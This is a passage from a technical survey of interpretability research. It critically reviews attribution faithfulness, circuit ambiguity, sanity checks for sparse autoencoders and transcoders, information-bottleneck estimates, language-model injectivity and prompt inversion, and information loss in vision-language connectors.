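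To demonstrate this, they built a method that adjusts the ranking directly to maximise the insertion score. On the classifier VGG16 it scored 0.729, while the best of 11 existing methods scored 0.487. Then, for each image, they found the internal channels that supported the original answer and switched them off one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the model's confidence most, until that confidence had fallen by half. With those channels off, the rankings from most existing methods kept between 36% and 42% of their insertion scores, but the optimised ranking kept 79%. Under the optimised ranking, the model was reaching the same answer largely without the features it had originally relied on.

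Starting from a completely black image, the same optimisation also made VGG16 predict the requested category in about 95% of cases, although the image contained no evidence for it.

Their remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any optimisation step that would push an internal activation further from its value on the original image. The strictest version lowered the surviving share of the score to 36% and the success rate on black images to 0.1%. Its insertion score of 0.512 was still higher than any existing method's. One check isn't enough, because a looser version had an unremarkable surviving share of 42% but still succeeded on 95% of black images.

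Zhang and McMillan tested only image classifiers. On a vision transformer, a version of the channel test did not separate the optimised rankings from those of two existing methods. They also treat the activations on the original image as the standard. Any partial image must change those activations somewhat, and Zhang and McMillan do not say how much change is too much.

Circuits in language models can also reroute. In the pruning replication, one node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full one. In another circuit, an attention head attended mainly to the name in the full model but equally to every word in the pruned one. The pruned head still worked because its remaining value nodes responded almost only to names. Comparing the circuit's answers with the full model's doesn't reveal either change, but comparing their activations on the same prompts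 does.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

The failures so far involve explanations that a better test could reject. A harder problem arises when several incompatible explanations all pass. For example, a network can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". Even if we know that it computes XOR, we don't know which intermediate steps it uses.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network is small enough that they could check every possible circuit, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates, or 45,543 in total.

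They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They tested each match with interventions, counting it only if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons. Even so, 159 matches passed, including some for each algorithm.

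The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches with an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

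These networks are far simpler than a transformer. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might be less severe in large models, but they argue that someone would have to show why. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for every component it leaves out. Choosing the smallest circuit isn't enough to decide between explanations, because very different circuits can be nearly the same size.

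Another group repeated the exercise on an XOR network with two neurons per layer and tried to distinguish the candidate circuits by testing them on noisy and unusually large inputs. When the network had been trained without noise, one circuit matched it better on noisy inputs and another on large ones, so the tests gave no reason to prefer either.

As with the toy cross-layer transcoder, the ambiguity matters more for finding out whether a model computed an intermediate step than for predicting its answers.

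### A theorem about feature attribution

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2024) proves a limit on a family of methods that includes integrated gradients and SHAP. The theorem assumes that a method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output (conservation). It also assumes that the method is linear, meaning that if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. Finally, the possible models must include sufficiently flexible functions, such as piecewise linear ones. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

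Someone might use the scores to decide a question about the model's behaviour near an input, such as whether increasing a feature would raise the output. Under these assumptions, for any decision rule, the rate of correct "yes" answers and the rate of correct "no" answers add up to no more than 1 in the worst case over the possible models. A coin toss also achieves a total of 1.

Suppose two models each take a single feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The first outputs $f(x) = x$. The second's output rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.5 at $x = 0.75$, then falls to 1 at $x = 1$. Both outputs go from 0 to 1 between baseline and input, so conservation forces the feature's score to be 1 in both models. But a small increase in the input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, and the identical scores don't show this difference.

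The theorem doesn't imply that these methods fail on every model or that their scores are meaningless. In the example, the score correctly gives the effect of moving the feature all the way to its baseline. The theorem also doesn't cover plain gradients, which don't satisfy conservation and have their own problems, such as the saturation described earlier. It doesn't apply to functions known to be linear either, so the edges of an attribution graph are safe to use within the local replacement model, but not as predictions about the original model, whose nonlinear steps the graph has frozen.

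Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question first and then running the model on inputs that answer it directly. In the one-feature case, evaluating each model at $x = 1.01$ is enough. A result from Xie and Al-Moubayed suggests that a simpler quantity can answer a question better. SHAP's scores for their linear probe did not predict the direction of a feature's effect on GPT-2, but the probe's own weights did, with a correlation of 0.41.

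### Plausible features from random networks

If a method finds equally convincing features in a network that has learned nothing, those features can't be good evidence of learning. Researchers have long tested image explanations for this problem by replacing a model's weights with random values and checking whether the explanation changes. Sarpong and Commey describe passing this test as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative.

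In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders fitted to trained Pythia models and to several randomised versions of them. The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. A language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to judge where the feature was active. In many settings, features from random transformers scored about as well as features from trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

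One possible reason is that language is already sparse and structured. A random network still turns "Texas" into a similar vector each time, so an autoencoder can find a "Texas" feature and a language model can describe it correctly, even though the network has learned nothing about Texas. Heap and colleagues did find one clear difference between trained and random models. Features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, while features in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth.

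Autoencoders can also score well when they are partly random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on real models but kept some parts at or near their random starting values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for normal autoencoders. In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the most common ones.

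These results don't extend to every method. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's raw dimensions without training a dictionary. Its procedure found no coherent features in randomly initialised versions of three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters.

Transcoders matter most for attribution graphs. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained transcoders on the same language model from different random starting points. Of the roughly 256,000 features in a dictionary for one layer of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, only about 20,400 had a close match in a second training run. Most of those also closely matched a single neuron in the original MLP.

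They then compared how the transcoder and the MLP respond to tiny changes in their input. On a scale where 1 means the responses have the same pattern, the full transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron-like features scored the same on their own, while the other features scored about 0.05. With one of two training methods, many of these other features had also stayed close to their random starting directions.

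In the last third of the layers, neuron-like features make up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders tested. In early layers they make up a third or less. A typical graph therefore contains many features of a kind that usually doesn't match across training runs. This doesn't make them all meaningless, since transcoders had features for specific two-word phrases that individual neurons almost never picked out. The comparison also covered only tiny changes, not the larger interventions used to test graphs. Preliminary results for two cross-layer transcoders suggest that features that write more to later layers resemble neurons less, which fits the depth collapse described earlier.

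Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend focusing on features that reappear across training runs and agree with the original MLP. They also tried starting each feature at a neuron's direction, which raised the share of features resembling a neuron from 11% to 92% and reached the same training loss faster. However, a feature that starts at a neuron's direction and stays close to it is weaker evidence than one that training moved there. Interventions on the original model are a separate safeguard. A random transformer may have a readable "Texas" feature, but replacing it with a "California" feature will not make the model answer "Sacramento".

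### Training models so that attributions hold

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trace many failures of attribution to ordinary training, which rewards a model only for its predictions. Nothing in that process makes the model's internal variables match the units of an explanation, or makes its response to a missing input meaningful. They propose making attribution part of the training, and call a model inherently interpretable, for a given kind of attribution and intervention, if its training ensures five conditions:

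- Nativeness: the variables that receive credit are part of the computation that produces the output.
- Agreement: the scores predict the effect of an intervention before anyone runs it.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for the kind of intervention that defines the scores.
- Interpretation: the human descriptions of the variables are accurate.
- Coverage: the variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the rest is reported.

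Suppose the scores predict a change of $\hat{\Delta}$ in a logit and the actual change is $\Delta$. Agreement requires $|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$ for a chosen tolerance $\xi$. Head A in the earlier example meets this condition only if $\xi$ is at least 1.4, the amount that head B compensated for.

Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and a layer of concepts between the transformer and the output. An automated system labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, and training pushed the model's internal variables to match the labels. The logit of a token $y$ is then an exact sum,

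$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is a residual that no concept explains. Nothing after the concept layer can compensate for a missing concept, so removing one there changes the logit by exactly its contribution. The model also learned to fill in masked words during training, so replacing a word with a mask doesn't give it an unfamiliar input.

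Madsen and colleagues compared models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of training compute. The layer imposed a small penalty that did not grow with scale, and their measures of interpretability improved as the models grew. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

The exact sum doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. If the residual contributes 9 to a logit and the concepts contribute 1, the sum is still exact but the concepts explain little of the logit, which is why the definition includes coverage. A concept can also encode more information than its label describes. If a "sports" variable also encoded gender, its score would correctly predict the effect of removing it, but its label would mislead the reader. Training penalises both problems but can't rule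 them out.

The guarantee also covers only the questions the designers chose in advance. Madsen and colleagues don't claim to explain every neuron or attention head, and the transformer below the concept layer could compute the same concept through many different circuits. For the Dallas prompt, we could measure exactly how much a "Texas" concept in such a model contributed to "Austin", but finding out how the model got from "Dallas" to "Texas" would still require the methods whose failures this section describes.

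## Measuring and limiting the information a layer carries

Researchers usually use information theory to study whether a layer has lost something about the input or has room to carry more, which attribution scores don't show. The theory's definitions are simple but hard to apply to a trained network, because an ordinary network adds no noise to its signals and a noiseless number can carry unlimited information.

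### Mutual information and the bottleneck objective

Suppose a prompt names Dallas, Houston, Oakland or Fresno with equal probability. Identifying the city takes two yes-or-no questions, so the uncertainty about it, its entropy $H(X)$, is 2 bits. The mutual information between the city $X$ and a layer's output $Z$ is the part of this uncertainty that $Z$ removes:

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z), \qquad H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

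Here $H(X \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ left for an ideal observer who has seen $Z$. If $Z$ identifies the city, no uncertainty is left and the mutual information is 2 bits. If $Z$ reveals only the state, two cities remain possible and the mutual information is 1 bit.

The data-processing inequality states that processing can't add information about the input. If $Z_2$ depends on $X$ only through $Z_1$, then

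$$I(X;Z_2) \le I(X;Z_1)$$

Once a layer has reduced the four cities to their states, no later layer can recover which city it was. In a transformer, this holds only if $Z_1$ includes everything the later layer reads. The vector at the last position alone can gain information about "Dallas" from one layer to the next, because attention brings it from another position.

Not all information is worth keeping. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, define the relevant information in a signal as what it reveals about some other variable $Y$. They look for the representation $Z$ that minimises

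$$I(X;Z) - \beta \, I(Z;Y)$$

The first term is the cost of remembering the input and the second is the benefit of predicting $Y$, with $\beta$ setting the exchange rate. If $Y$ is the state capital, the four cities give these values:

| What $Z$ keeps | $I(X;Z)$ | $I(Z;Y)$ | Objective at $\beta = 2$ | Objective at $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| The state | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
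| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $\beta = 2$, the best choice is to keep the state and discard the city. At $\beta = 0.5$, even the state is not worth keeping.

### How binning changes the answer

Suppose a layer represents each city by a single number: 0.00 for Dallas, 0.01 for Houston, 1.00 for Oakland and 1.01 for Fresno. Each city has its own value, so the exact mutual information is 2 bits. Researchers who estimate it from activations often sort the values into bins first. With bins 0.1 wide, Dallas and Houston share a bin, as do Oakland and Fresno, and the estimate is 1 bit. Bins 0.005 wide give 2 bits, and a single bin 2 wide gives 0.

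Nothing in the network determines which of these widths to use, because the next layer receives the unbinned numbers. The estimate can also change when the network's function doesn't. For example, if we multiply the layer's output by 100 and divide the next layer's weights by 100, bins 0.1 wide give 2 bits instead of 1. Adding random noise before measuring has a similar effect to binning. Noise of about 0.1 would hide the difference between Dallas and Houston but not the one between Texas and California.

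Measuring mutual information without binning the activations doesn't help. In a noiseless network with continuous inputs, the exact mutual information between the input and a layer's activations is generally infinite. For a finite dataset in which every example produces a different activation, every layer gives the same value, the logarithm of the number of examples.

### The dispute over compression

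Researchers argued for years about this problem's role in deep learning. In 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that deep networks learn by solving the bottleneck problem. Two years later Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported measurements on a small network that classified 12-bit inputs. They sorted each neuron's activation into 30 bins and saw a short fitting phase, in which the layers gained information about the right answer, followed by a longer compression phase, in which the layers lost information about the input. They suggested that this loss is why deep networks generalise well.

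Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment with ReLU instead of tanh, and the compression phase disappeared. They explain the difference with a single neuron. A tanh neuron's output always lies between −1 and 1. As its input weight grows during training, the output is nearly always close to one of these limits, so almost all inputs fall into two bins and the estimated information drops to about 1 bit. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so it spreads over more and more bins and the estimate keeps rising. Saxe and colleagues also found that some networks generalised without compressing, while others compressed without generalising.

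Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen report in *Information Bottleneck* (2021) that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied during peer review that "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", and produced a ReLU network that did compress. Saxe and colleagues tried two other estimators and still saw no compression. Shwartz-Ziv's *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists later studies that did observe compression, some with ReLU.

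In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Goldfeld and colleagues removed the ambiguity by changing the network instead of the estimator. They added noise to the hidden layers as part of the network's own operation, which makes the mutual information finite and meaningful. The mutual information fell during training when the activations for inputs of the same class moved closer together. They concluded that the earlier binned estimates had been measuring this clustering, in networks where the exact mutual information is uninformative.

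Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks whose activations can take only a few values, so that they could calculate the mutual information exactly. The output layer compressed in every experiment. In networks with tanh activations, the last hidden layer was the only hidden layer that compressed, and in networks with ReLU, none did. Larger networks lost no information, even at low precision. Compression can therefore be real, but it isn't a general feature of how networks learn.

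### Language models keep the whole prompt

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a language model almost surely produces different vectors at the last position for two different prompts.

The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, an especially strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Some weights give the two prompts different final vectors, so the function isn't zero everywhere. Randomly chosen initial weights therefore have probability zero of making the two vectors equal. Gradient descent doesn't collapse any region with volume into the set where the function is zero, so the result still holds after training. Because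 the number of possible prompts is finite, the result holds for all pairs of prompts at once.

The theorem assumes that the model reads left to right and has a finite vocabulary and context length. The model's components must be real-analytic, which allows activation functions such as GELU but not ReLU. The initial weights must come from a continuous distribution, and training must consist of finitely many gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. The theorem allows mini-batches but, as stated, doesn't include adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which developers usually use to train large models. It also assumes exact real arithmetic, whereas computers round. Someone could still build a model that fails the test, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

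Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also looked for collisions in real models. They compared the last-position vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none closer than $10^{-6}$, their threshold for a collision. In Llama 3.1 8B the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. Rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits produced no collisions. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, none of which collided.

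Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the text from the vectors. It tries candidate tokens for the first position until one reproduces the observed vector, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 small, it recovered every token in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. It needs the vectors at all positions of a layer, and no efficient way is known to recover the prompt from the last vector alone. The result also applies only to real text. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that an input made of arbitrary vectors that don't correspond to tokens can reproduce a model's output without resembling the original input at all.

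If the last vector identifies the prompt, then $H(X \mid Z) = 0$ and $I(X;Z) = H(X)$ in every layer. The same is true before training. Total mutual information therefore can't distinguish an early layer from a late one, or a trained model from a random one. In the Dallas prompt, if attention heads pass on "Texas" but not "Dallas", the final vectors for Dallas and Houston should still differ slightly. Strictly speaking, no information is lost, but the difference may be too small for any later layer to use.

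### Usable information and linear probes

A more practical question is how much information a particular kind of decoder can extract. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a family of decoders, each of which takes $Z$ and assigns probabilities to the values of $Y$. The usable information is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = H(Y) - \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[ -\log_2 f(Y \mid Z) \right]$$

The last term is the average surprise, in bits, that remains when using the best decoder in the family. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information.

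If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear decoders in the four-number example, the full bit about the state is usable, because one threshold separates Texas from California. An unlimited decoder would also get a full bit about whether the city is the first or second of its pair, but a linear decoder gets almost nothing, because the positions alternate as the values increase: first at 0.00, second at 0.01, first at 1.00, second at 1.01.

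If a later layer amplifies the small differences and writes 0, 1, 0, 1 in a separate coordinate, a linear decoder can read that bit too. Usable information has increased although total information hasn't, so the data-processing inequality doesn't hold for usable information. Much of what a network's layers do may be making information usable in this way.

A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations, estimates how much information is linearly usable. If a probe for two equally common states has a cross-entropy of 0.2 bits on new examples, at least 0.8 of the 1 bit is linearly usable. A failed probe shows only that a linear decoder trained on that much data couldn't find the information. Nikolaou and colleagues say that such a failure doesn't mean the information is missing. Claims that information is lost at the connector between a vision encoder and a language model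 often rest on what a trained decoder can recover, so they can have the same limitation. A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information.

### Three recent measurements

Several groups have nevertheless estimated mutual information inside language models. Each of the three estimates below depends on a choice comparable to the bin width, so they are best read as measures of how accessible the information is or how the activations are arranged.

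**FlowNIB.** Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues (2026), in *FlowNIB*, compare models that read text in both directions, such as RoBERTa, with models that read only left to right, such as GPT-2. For each layer they train a small "critic" network $T$ to tell real pairs of input and activation from shuffled ones. Any critic gives a lower bound on the mutual information, here in natural units (nats):

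$$I(X;Z) \ge \mathbb{E}_{p(x,z)}[T(x,z)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(z)}\left[ e^{T(x,z)} \right]$$

A better critic gives a higher bound. The same method is used to estimate $I(Z;Y)$, and both figures are normalised by the representation's effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary substantially.

An earlier version, *How Bidirectionality Helps Language Models Learn Better via Dynamic Bottleneck Estimation* (2025), tested models of up to 762 million parameters on 16 datasets, after fine-tuning each model on the task. Averaged over layers, the two-way models had higher information scores for both the input and the answer. RoBERTa-base, with 125 million parameters, scored higher than the left-to-right MobileLLM with 600 million. The two-way models were also more accurate, with the best averaging 84.7% on nine classification tasks, compared with 76.6%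 for the best left-to-right model.

The critic is a limited decoder, so its estimate is closer to the usable information than to the total. Given the injectivity theorem, the left-to-right models probably haven't lost the input, but it may be harder for the critic to extract. The two groups of models also differ in training data and objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading direction.

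The reported phases of fitting and compression are even weaker evidence. FlowNIB trains its estimator with an objective that shifts gradually from $I(X;Z)$ to $I(Z;Y)$, while the language model's weights stay fixed. A fall in the estimated $I(X;Z)$ may therefore come from this schedule. The paper's earlier version even lists the two phases among the conditions a valid plot must meet.

**InfoRidge.** Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *The Generalization Ridge*, ask how much each layer reveals about the correct next token. They avoid both bins and critics by working with similarities between examples. For $N$ prompts they build an $N \times N$ matrix $G_Z$, whose entries are high when two prompts have similar last-position vectors, and a matrix $G_Y$ for the embeddings of the correct next tokens. After scaling each matrix so that its diagonal sums to 1, they calculate

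$$\hat{I}(Z;Y) = S(G_Z) + S(G_Y) - S(G_Z \circ G_Y), \qquad S(G) = -\operatorname{tr}(G \log G)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The estimate is high when prompts that look alike to the layer also have similar answers.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 small and medium, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning, question-answering and summarisation tasks. The estimate always rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle or upper-middle layers, and fell towards the end. They call the peak a "generalization ridge" and suggest that later layers specialise in memorising the training data. Their clearest example is GPT-2 small on an artificial task of continuing number sequences that wrap around at 13, where the unfamiliar sequences wrap around at other numbers.

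| Output taken after | Estimated information | Accuracy, familiar sequences | Accuracy, unfamiliar sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 0.188 | 0.2% | 35.4% |
| Layer 10 | 0.272 | 53.4% | 56.9% |
| Layer 11 | 0.248 | 79.2% | 52.7% |
| Layer 12 | 0.019 | 93.2% | 50.0% |

The drop on unfamiliar sequences, from 56.9% to 50.0%, fits the explanation. But the estimate falls by 93% between layers 10 and 12 while accuracy on familiar sequences rises by 40 points, so the estimate can't be measuring mutual information. If the 13 possible answers are equally common, a model that gets 93.2% of them right must have at least 3.1 of the 3.7 bits needed to identify the answer (by Fano's inequality, which links error rates to remaining uncertainty). The final layer must carry at least that much, because the model computes its answer from that layer.

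The likely cause is the similarity function. Chang and colleagues scale every vector to length 1 and use a Gaussian kernel with a fixed width of 1, so even two vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0.37. If the last layer's vectors all point in roughly the same direction, every pair has a similarity close to 1 and the estimate is close to zero, even when small differences separate the answers perfectly. Other kernels changed the size of the estimates but not the pattern. The ridge may well be a real change in how layers arrange their activations, but it doesn't show that late layers lose information about the answer.

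In the largest study, *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) followed OLMo2 models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters through training, using saved checkpoints and 10,000 samples of web text. They scale each activation vector to length 1, compare it with 100 random directions, and turn the similarities into a soft assignment, so that a vector belongs partly to several bins. They measure information about the current token as the entropy of the assignments over all vectors, minus the average entropy among vectors for the same token. They then average this over layers and divide it by the largest possible entropy, which gives a scale from 0 to 1.

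They measure information about the following text in the same way and define a model's "optimality" as

$$\frac{\hat{I}(Y;Z)}{\hat{I}(X;Z)}$$

where $X$ is the current token, alone or with up to three tokens before it, and $Y$ is an equally long stretch of what follows. In the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, both quantities rose early in training. Information about the input then fell slowly and the ratio moved towards 1. The 1-billion-parameter model went through the first phase but later drifted away from 1. Not every large model followed the pattern, since the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia was still gaining information late in its much shorter training.

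Across 47 open models, the ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks. Information about the following text had no significant correlation on its own. Information about which of two responses human raters preferred had a correlation of 0.76.

Conklin and colleagues treat a ratio of 1 as the limit of optimal compression, based on the data-processing inequality. They note that the true limit may be stricter, so a model below 1 could already be as compressed as possible. The inequality also requires $X$ to be the model's whole input. If $X$ is shorter, the activation depends on earlier tokens too, and these can help predict $Y$, so the ratio could legitimately exceed 1. Some four-token estimates appear to cross the limit, which the paper attributes to sparse data.

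The measured values also depend on the soft bins. Using 50 directions instead of 100 changed the values but not the two phases. Under the injectivity theorem, however, a vector always identifies the current token, so the exact information about it is the same at every checkpoint, and "forgetting" here doesn't mean that the token has become unrecoverable. The quantity that falls during training must be coarser, such as how tightly the vectors for one token cluster by direction. Conklin and colleagues say that they aren't estimating the true entropy, only a quantity that is useful for comparing models, and its correlation with performance suggests that it is useful.

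### Adding noise to a trained model

If the network itself adds noise, mutual information becomes finite without arbitrary bins. In *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy*, a survey of information theory in multimodal learning, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe noisy encoders as standard in this kind of bottleneck method for that reason.

Schulz and colleagues used the idea for attribution in *Restricting the Flow* (2020). They take a trained image classifier, keep its weights fixed, and replace each activation $R$ in one layer with a mixture of signal and noise:

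$$Z = \lambda R + (1 - \lambda)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

The noise has the activation's usual mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. At $\lambda = 1$ the signal passes unchanged, and at $\lambda = 0$ only noise gets through. For one image, an optimiser then chooses a separate $\lambda$ for each activation to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \beta \sum D_{\text{KL}}\big( p(Z \mid R) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2) \big)$$

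The first term favours keeping the original classification. The second penalises information, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the mixture and pure noise. For an activation two standard deviations above its mean, this divergence is 1.2 bits at $\lambda = 0.5$, 4.9 bits at $\lambda = 0.9$ and infinite at $\lambda = 1$. The divergence that remains at each location after optimisation is its attribution score. A region with a score near zero could be replaced by noise without changing the classification.

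Later work applied the method to transformers, and then to models such as CLIP, which matches images with captions by turning both into vectors. CLIP has no fixed classes, so Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023) replaced the classification term with the similarity between the noisy representation of one input and the vector of the other. The resulting scores show which parts of an image matter for a particular caption.

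Scores in bits are easier to interpret than most attribution scores, but they describe the network with noise added. The network was not trained on activations mixed with noise, and *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026) gives this as a reason to doubt the faithfulness of bottlenecks added after training. The scores also depend on $\beta$ and on the chosen layer. Finally, the optimisation could select a set of activations that preserves the answer but that the network doesn't normally rely on, as happened with the optimised pixel rankings described earlier.

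### Training a model to communicate less

Murphy instead puts the bottlenecks in before training. The model is a small vision transformer with 12 layers of three attention heads each. Its positions are image patches, and, as in a language model, only attention moves information between them. Murphy places a bottleneck on the output of all 36 heads, which together form a cut, a set of connections whose removal would block every path between patches. Each bottleneck encodes its head's update $\Delta$ as a noisy message $z$, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an update for the residual stream. The model classifies the image from the average of the patches' final representations, so it can still do so if no messages get through.

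The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \beta \sum_{\text{heads, patches}} \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\text{KL}}\big( q(z \mid \Delta) \,\|\, p(z) \big) \right]$$

where $q(z \mid \Delta)$ is the distribution of the message given the update, and $p(z)$ is a fixed standard Gaussian that doesn't depend on the image. If a head sends pure standard noise, it pays nothing and communicates nothing. To see why the cost limits the information sent, let $q(z)$ be the distribution of messages averaged over all updates. Then

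$$\mathbb{E}_{\Delta}\left[ D_{\text{KL}}\big( q(z \mid \Delta) \,\|\, p(z) \big) \right] = I(\Delta; z) + D_{\text{KL}}\big( q(z) \,\|\, p(z) \big) \ge I(\Delta; z)$$

because a divergence is never negative. By the data-processing inequality, the decoded update can't carry more about $\Delta$ than $z$ does.

The bound can be loose. Suppose a head sends either +2 or −2, equally often, with noise of standard deviation 0.2. The two messages are almost perfectly distinguishable, so the head sends 1 bit, but the formula gives 3.13 nats, or 4.5 bits. Training pushes heads towards codes for which the formula gives lower values, but the result is still an upper limit on the information sent.

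Murphy trained models with different values of $\beta$ on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The middle rows below are approximate.

| Communication through attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (attention removed) | 69.2% |
| At most about 0.14 bits per patch | 70–71% |
| At most about 1.4 bits per patch | 72–73% |
| Bottlenecks present but free ($\beta = 0$) | About 77% |
| Ordinary vision transformer | 78.2% |

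Over much of the range, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of information communicated, so each extra point of accuracy required multiplying that amount by a roughly constant factor. Bottlenecks with no penalty on information still lowered accuracy by about a point, which suggests that the added encoders and decoders slightly reduce accuracy themselves.

A heavier communication penalty also makes the models easier to study. Only one of the 36 heads was active at $\beta = 10$, compared with four at $\beta = 4$, 14 at $\beta = 1$ and all 36 at $\beta = 0.01$. The single head at $\beta = 10$ seemed to mark patches that belong to a repeated pattern. To test this, Murphy copied a patch to 4, 16 or 64 other places in the same image, and the head's message shifted further with each increase. Another head, from the $\beta = 4$ model, showed no such trend. Training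 with two other random seeds also produced a head that responded to repetition. The later ICML 2026 version, *Transformers as Communication Systems*, extends the analysis to self-supervised learning, where the model trains without class labels.

Each value of $\beta$ requires training a new model, and the information penalty changes what that model learns, so these results describe the restricted models. Even models close together on the $\beta$ scale differ. The repetition head is in the last layer at $\beta = 10$, while the most similar head at $\beta = 1$ is in a middle layer. When Murphy compared the four active heads at $\beta = 4$ with the 14 at $\beta = 1$, few pairs carried very similar information. The accuracy figures show how little communication can be enough for a model trained to limit it. They can't be used to estimate how much an ordinary vision transformer sends, because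 its attention outputs are noiseless, so there is no finite number of bits to compare with the 1.4.

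## Bottlenecks found where modules meet

Murphy built bottlenecks into a model before training it. Systems made of several modules may also have unplanned bottlenecks, because engineers often train the modules separately and join them afterwards. The six-fingered hand that Gemma 3 miscounted is a possible example, since the vision encoder may already have lost the sixth finger. Recent studies have looked for information loss and narrow channels between a vision encoder and a language model, and between a vision-language model and the module that moves a robot's arm.

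### From image patches to image tokens

A vision encoder produces a vector for each patch of an image, but a language model can't use these vectors directly, because they have the wrong length and don't resemble the vectors it receives for words. A small network called a connector, or projector, converts them into image tokens. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) looked for information loss in the connectors of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

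| Model | Connector | Vectors in | Vectors out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Two-layer MLP | 576 of length 1,024 | 576 of length 4,096 |
| Idefics2 | Attention-based resampler | 576 of length 1,152 | 64 of length 4,096 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Merges groups of four patches, then an MLP | 576 of length 1,280 | 144 of length 3,584 |

LLaVA's connector outputs four times as many numbers as it receives, so it doesn't obviously have to discard anything, while the other two connectors output fewer than they receive.

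The first test compares each image's neighbours before and after the connector. Li and colleagues averaged the vectors of each image into one and found the $k$ images with the most similar averages. The neighbour overlap of image $x$ is the share of these neighbours that stay the same:

$$R(x,k) = \frac{\left| N_{\text{before}}(x,k) \cap N_{\text{after}}(x,k) \right|}{k}$$

If two of an image's three nearest neighbours stay the same, its overlap is 0.67. On three sets of images, with $k$ at 10, 50 and 100, the average overlap was around one half for LLaVA and Idefics2, and only about a tenth for Qwen2.5-VL. The highest value was 0.62, for LLaVA.

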